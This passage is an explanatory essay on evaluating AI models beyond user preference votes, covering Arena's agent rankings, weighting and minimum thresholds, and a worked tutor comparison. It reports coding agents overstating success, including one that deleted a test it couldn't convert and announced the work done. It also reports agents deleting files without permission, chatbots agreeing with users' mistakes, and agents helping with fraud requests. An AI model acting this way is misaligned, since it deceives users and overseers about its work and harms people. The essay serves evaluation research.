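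During training, developers need a measure that the training doesn't use. They can have specialists check a few hundred answers from each version and plot the results beside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the specialists' scores level off or fall, the training has probably passed the peak that Gao and colleagues described. Fresh comparisons of the newest answers can help repair the reward model, as in the 2017 robot experiments, but they only fix mistakes that the judges can see.

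Developers can also end up optimizing for the check itself. If a developer saves 50 versions during training and releases the one with the best score on a medical test, that score is inflated by the luck shown in the table. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set of medical questions that nobody looks at until they have chosen a version.

Expert testers' doubts are harder to act on because they may be vague, but the developer can use them to design a precise test. When testers say that a chatbot feels off, the developer can ask for the conversations that bothered them, write 200 similar prompts in which the user is plainly wrong, and count how often the old and new versions agree with the user. If the old version agrees 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Such a test takes a few days, and the developer can hold the launch until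 it is done.

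## Combining preference with other measures

Suppose the developer's test shows that a new chatbot agrees with users' mistakes more often than the old one, while a user trial shows that people like it more. Both results can be right, so collecting more votes won't settle whether to launch it, and someone has to decide how much each result matters.

### Arena's ratings of agents

Arena has had to combine different kinds of evidence since 4 June 2026, when it began to rank agents. These are models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to do a job in many steps. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, and agents used tools about 16 times in an average session. To vote between two agents, a person would have to set the same job twice and inspect both results. Arena's agent ranking avoids this by using no pairwise comparisons. Arena picks a model at random for each session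 and records how the work goes. The original ranking used five signals:

| Signal | What Arena records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user finally presses "approve" or "disapprove" | User |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's praise outnumbers their complaints | User |
| Response to correction | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix | User |
| Recovery from errors | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails | Computer |
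| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with one drawn at random from the pool. If $\bar{Y}_m$ is the average result in sessions with model $m$, and there are $K$ models, the estimate in its simplest form is

$$\text{effect}_m=\bar{Y}_m-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{Y}_j.$$

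Suppose users confirm success in 70% of sessions with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The baseline is their average, 60%, so A's effect is +10 points, B's is zero and C's is −10. If a fourth model with a 20% success rate is added, the baseline falls to 50% and A's effect doubles, though A hasn't improved. Like Bradley–Terry scores, these effects only measure models relative to each other.

Arena assigns models at random, so differences between users' jobs don't distort the comparison, and no user has to guess how the work would have gone with a different model.

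On 13 August, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with a "net improvement" of 12.19%, according to Arena (2026). Arena estimates each signal's effect separately and then averages them, so the figure mixes approval with failed commands and doesn't mean that the model completed 12% more tasks than a typical one. An equally weighted average can still give the signals unequal influence. If models differ by up to 30 points in praise but only 2 points in how often they invent tools, praise will determine almost the whole ranking.

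### How much of the score is approval

Three of the five signals record whether the user approved. They are better evidence than most votes on Arena's text board, since the user has given the agent a real job and seen the result. But a pleased user may press "approve" and also write "looks great", so the average counts the same approval twice. If a more confident manner raised an agent's three approval signals by 5 points each, while careless work lowered the other two by 5 points each, its average would still rise by 1 point.

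In November, Arena revised the ranking and replaced the percentages with index scores. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models and lists four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, steerability (the response to correction) and reliability with commands. It doesn't list invented tools as a signal. If the four signals count equally and keep their June definitions, approval now makes up three quarters of the score, and the confident but careless agent would gain 2.5 points.

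On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led this index with 1,487 points, 107 more than the runner-up. On task completion alone, it came second with 1,338, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,346. That eight-point gap may be noise, but Fable's overall lead came from the other signals. Judging by these figures, someone who only wants the job finished has little reason to pay for Fable, which cost a median of $33.11 per task, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet.

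The signal for corrections can also penalise an agent for making fewer mistakes. Suppose that in 100 tasks agent A makes 10 easy mistakes and 10 hard ones. When users point them out, it fixes nine of the easy ones and five of the hard ones, a success rate of 70%. Agent B makes only the 10 hard mistakes and fixes five, so it scores 50%, even though it leaves fewer mistakes unfixed than A (five rather than six). Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the agents' work determines which tasks need correcting. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting unfixed mistakes across all sessions.

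### Failures that users may approve

A user can also approve a job that the agent hasn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes "bluff" by leaving part of a task undone and presenting the result as complete. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2%. One agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, though it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A user who read only the announcement could have approved the work without knowing about the deletion.

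Arena's Alignment Index, the October 2026 comparison of 27 models over 90,000 sessions, covers failures of this kind, including false claims about checks, and more direct harm, such as deleting files without permission. Arena reports that GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. If the sessions were split equally, each model appeared in about 3,300. That is enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 3% one, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would probably not appear in that many.

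Evaluators have to provoke rarer dangers to study them. Arena did this for its first safety ranking of agents, published on 3 December 2026. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, including requests for help with fraud and hacking. It gave each request five times to 15 models that anyone can download, on machines with no internet connection. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

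User approval would be a misleading measure here, because a fraudster will approve of an agent that helps with the fraud. Reading only the agent's last message could also mislead, because in 29.5% of cases the agent had already started using a tool before it refused.

### Two tutors and three measures

Suppose a school is choosing between two tutoring assistants, P and Q. It measures how often students prefer each one, how often each one's statements are correct, and what share of students pass a test a month later.

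| | Preference | Accuracy | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Students prefer P, but they learn more with Q. To get a single score, the school can give preference a weight of $w$ and split the rest equally between accuracy and learning:

$$\text{P}=0.60w+\frac{1-w}{2}(0.80+0.40)=0.60,$$

$$\text{Q}=0.40w+\frac{1-w}{2}(0.85+0.60)=0.725-0.325w.$$

P leads only if $w$ is more than $0.125/0.325$, or about 38%. With equal weights on all three measures, Q leads by 0.617 to 0.60. With half the weight on preference, P leads by 0.60 to 0.563. The threshold also depends on how the remaining weight is split between the other two measures. It falls to 20% if all of that weight goes to accuracy, on which the tutors hardly differ, and rises to 50% if it all goes to learning.

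The school can't work out from the table which weight is right. A school that cares mostly about exam results and one that mostly wants reluctant pupils to enjoy maths could agree on every number and still choose different tutors.

Facts do bear on the choice, however. If the school values students' preferences only as a sign of how much they will learn, preference should get little or no weight, because the test already measures learning. If the school expects students to spend more time with a tutor they like, it can measure that time directly. Preference deserves substantial weight only if the school cares whether students like their lessons, apart from what they learn.

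The scale of each measure also acts as a weight. Suppose the school gives preference a weight of 40%, which puts P narrowly ahead. If the school then rescales each measure so that the best tutor gets 1 and the worst gets 0, P scores 1 for preference and 0 for the rest, and Q wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Now suppose the school adds a third tutor with an accuracy of only 0.35 and middling results for preference and learning. P's rescaled accuracy rises from 0 to 0.90, and P beats Q by 0.67 to 0.60, though neither P nor Q has changed. Using rankings instead of scores wouldn't solve the problem, because Arrow's theorem applies to criteria as well as voters.

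Chance can also affect which tutor comes out ahead. If 50 students used each tutor, the margin of error on the 20-point gap in learning is about 19 points. If Q's true pass rate were 0.50 instead of 0.60, P would lead at any preference weight above 27%. The school should therefore calculate the weight at which the lead switches, and check whether it stays on the same side of the school's chosen weight when the measurements vary within their margins of error.

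### Weights, minimums and separate scores

An evaluator who publishes fixed weights before seeing the results can't adjust them to favour a particular model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, publishes the weights for its index. In the October version, knowledge work, coding, science and general ability count for a quarter each. One test of factual knowledge contributes 10% of the index for accuracy and 5% for avoiding made-up answers. That ratio is a judgment about how bad a confident falsehood is compared with a gap in knowledge. The new version also changed several tests, and the gap between the leading model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. A reader who saw only the two gaps might think open models had suddenly fallen behind.

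Combining measures with fixed weights lets a strength on one make up for a weakness on another. This is reasonable for speed and style, and Arena's factuality ranking combines truth and popularity in the same way. But if preference has enough weight, a charming AI tutor could rank first even if students learned nothing from it.

A minimum threshold prevents that. If the school requires half of the students to pass the test, it rejects P, however much students like it. If it requires 35%, both tutors qualify, and the school can let students choose P. Setting the minimum is also a value judgment, but there is often a natural choice. If 45% of students pass with a textbook alone, P seems to leave them worse off, which is a better objection to P than a low weighted total.

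The drawback of a minimum is that a small difference in score can decide whether a system is accepted. With 50 students, a tutor whose true pass rate is 55% would miss a 50% minimum about one time in five. Minimums are most useful against serious harm, where wrongly rejecting a good system does less harm than accepting a dangerous one. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems is a minimum of this kind.

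The evaluator can also publish each measure separately and let readers weigh them. In August 2026, Arena wrote that a single ranking based only on performance was "no longer sufficient" for agents, and it added task categories and cost per task. Its safety ranking and Alignment Index are separate from the Coding Index, so readers can see if a model often complies with fraudsters even when it scores well on coding.

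When quality, cost and time are reported separately, some choices can be made without weighting them. In the November Coding Index, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291, cost $2.17 per task and took 17 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 1,279, cost $13.43 and took 27 minutes. Carbon did better on all three measures, so on these figures it is the better choice however they are weighted. Choosing between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is harder, because Fable scores almost 200 points more but costs 15 times as much and takes an hour. A bank repairing its payment system may pay for Fable, while a student building a hobby website probably won't.

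Separate reporting works well when the person choosing also bears the consequences, but badly for fraud, because a fraudster can use the safety ranking to find the model most likely to comply. A minimum safety standard that the developer enforces gives better protection against harms to other people. When one choice binds everyone, as when the school can buy only one tutor, someone has to weigh the measures. It is better to write the weights down so that parents and teachers can dispute them.

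The school could sensibly start by ruling out any tutor that leaves students worse off than a textbook, then any that another tutor beats on every measure. If P and Q both remain, the school has to decide whether students' preference deserves more than 38% of the weight. If its main purpose is to teach maths, that much weight seems hard to justify, and the school should choose Q.

### When a vote is enough

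How much an evaluator needs besides votes depends on what people can judge when they vote:

| Type of task | Examples | What preference shows | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | A goldfish poem, a birthday picture | Settles the matter for that person | Nothing, unless everyone must share one result |
| Results users can check at once | A spreadsheet formula, a web page button | Good evidence, if people try the result before voting | Test a sample of the results |
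| Hidden errors | Drug interactions, eviction law, code that leaks passwords | Mostly whether the answer is clear and convincing | Specialists, searches or security tests |
| Delayed effects | Tutoring, career advice | How the help seems at the time | Measure the outcome when the benefit should appear |
| Effects on others | Quarrels, fake reviews, fraud | What suits the user | Ask or observe the people affected, and set minimums |

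A single request can belong in several rows. When a shop owner asks an agent to build an online shop, the colours are a matter of taste, and a few clicks will show whether the basket works. The owner probably can't tell whether the site exposes customers' card numbers, and the customers, who would bear most of the harm, don't vote. An evaluator should first have a security specialist reject the unsafe designs, and can then let owners choose among the rest.
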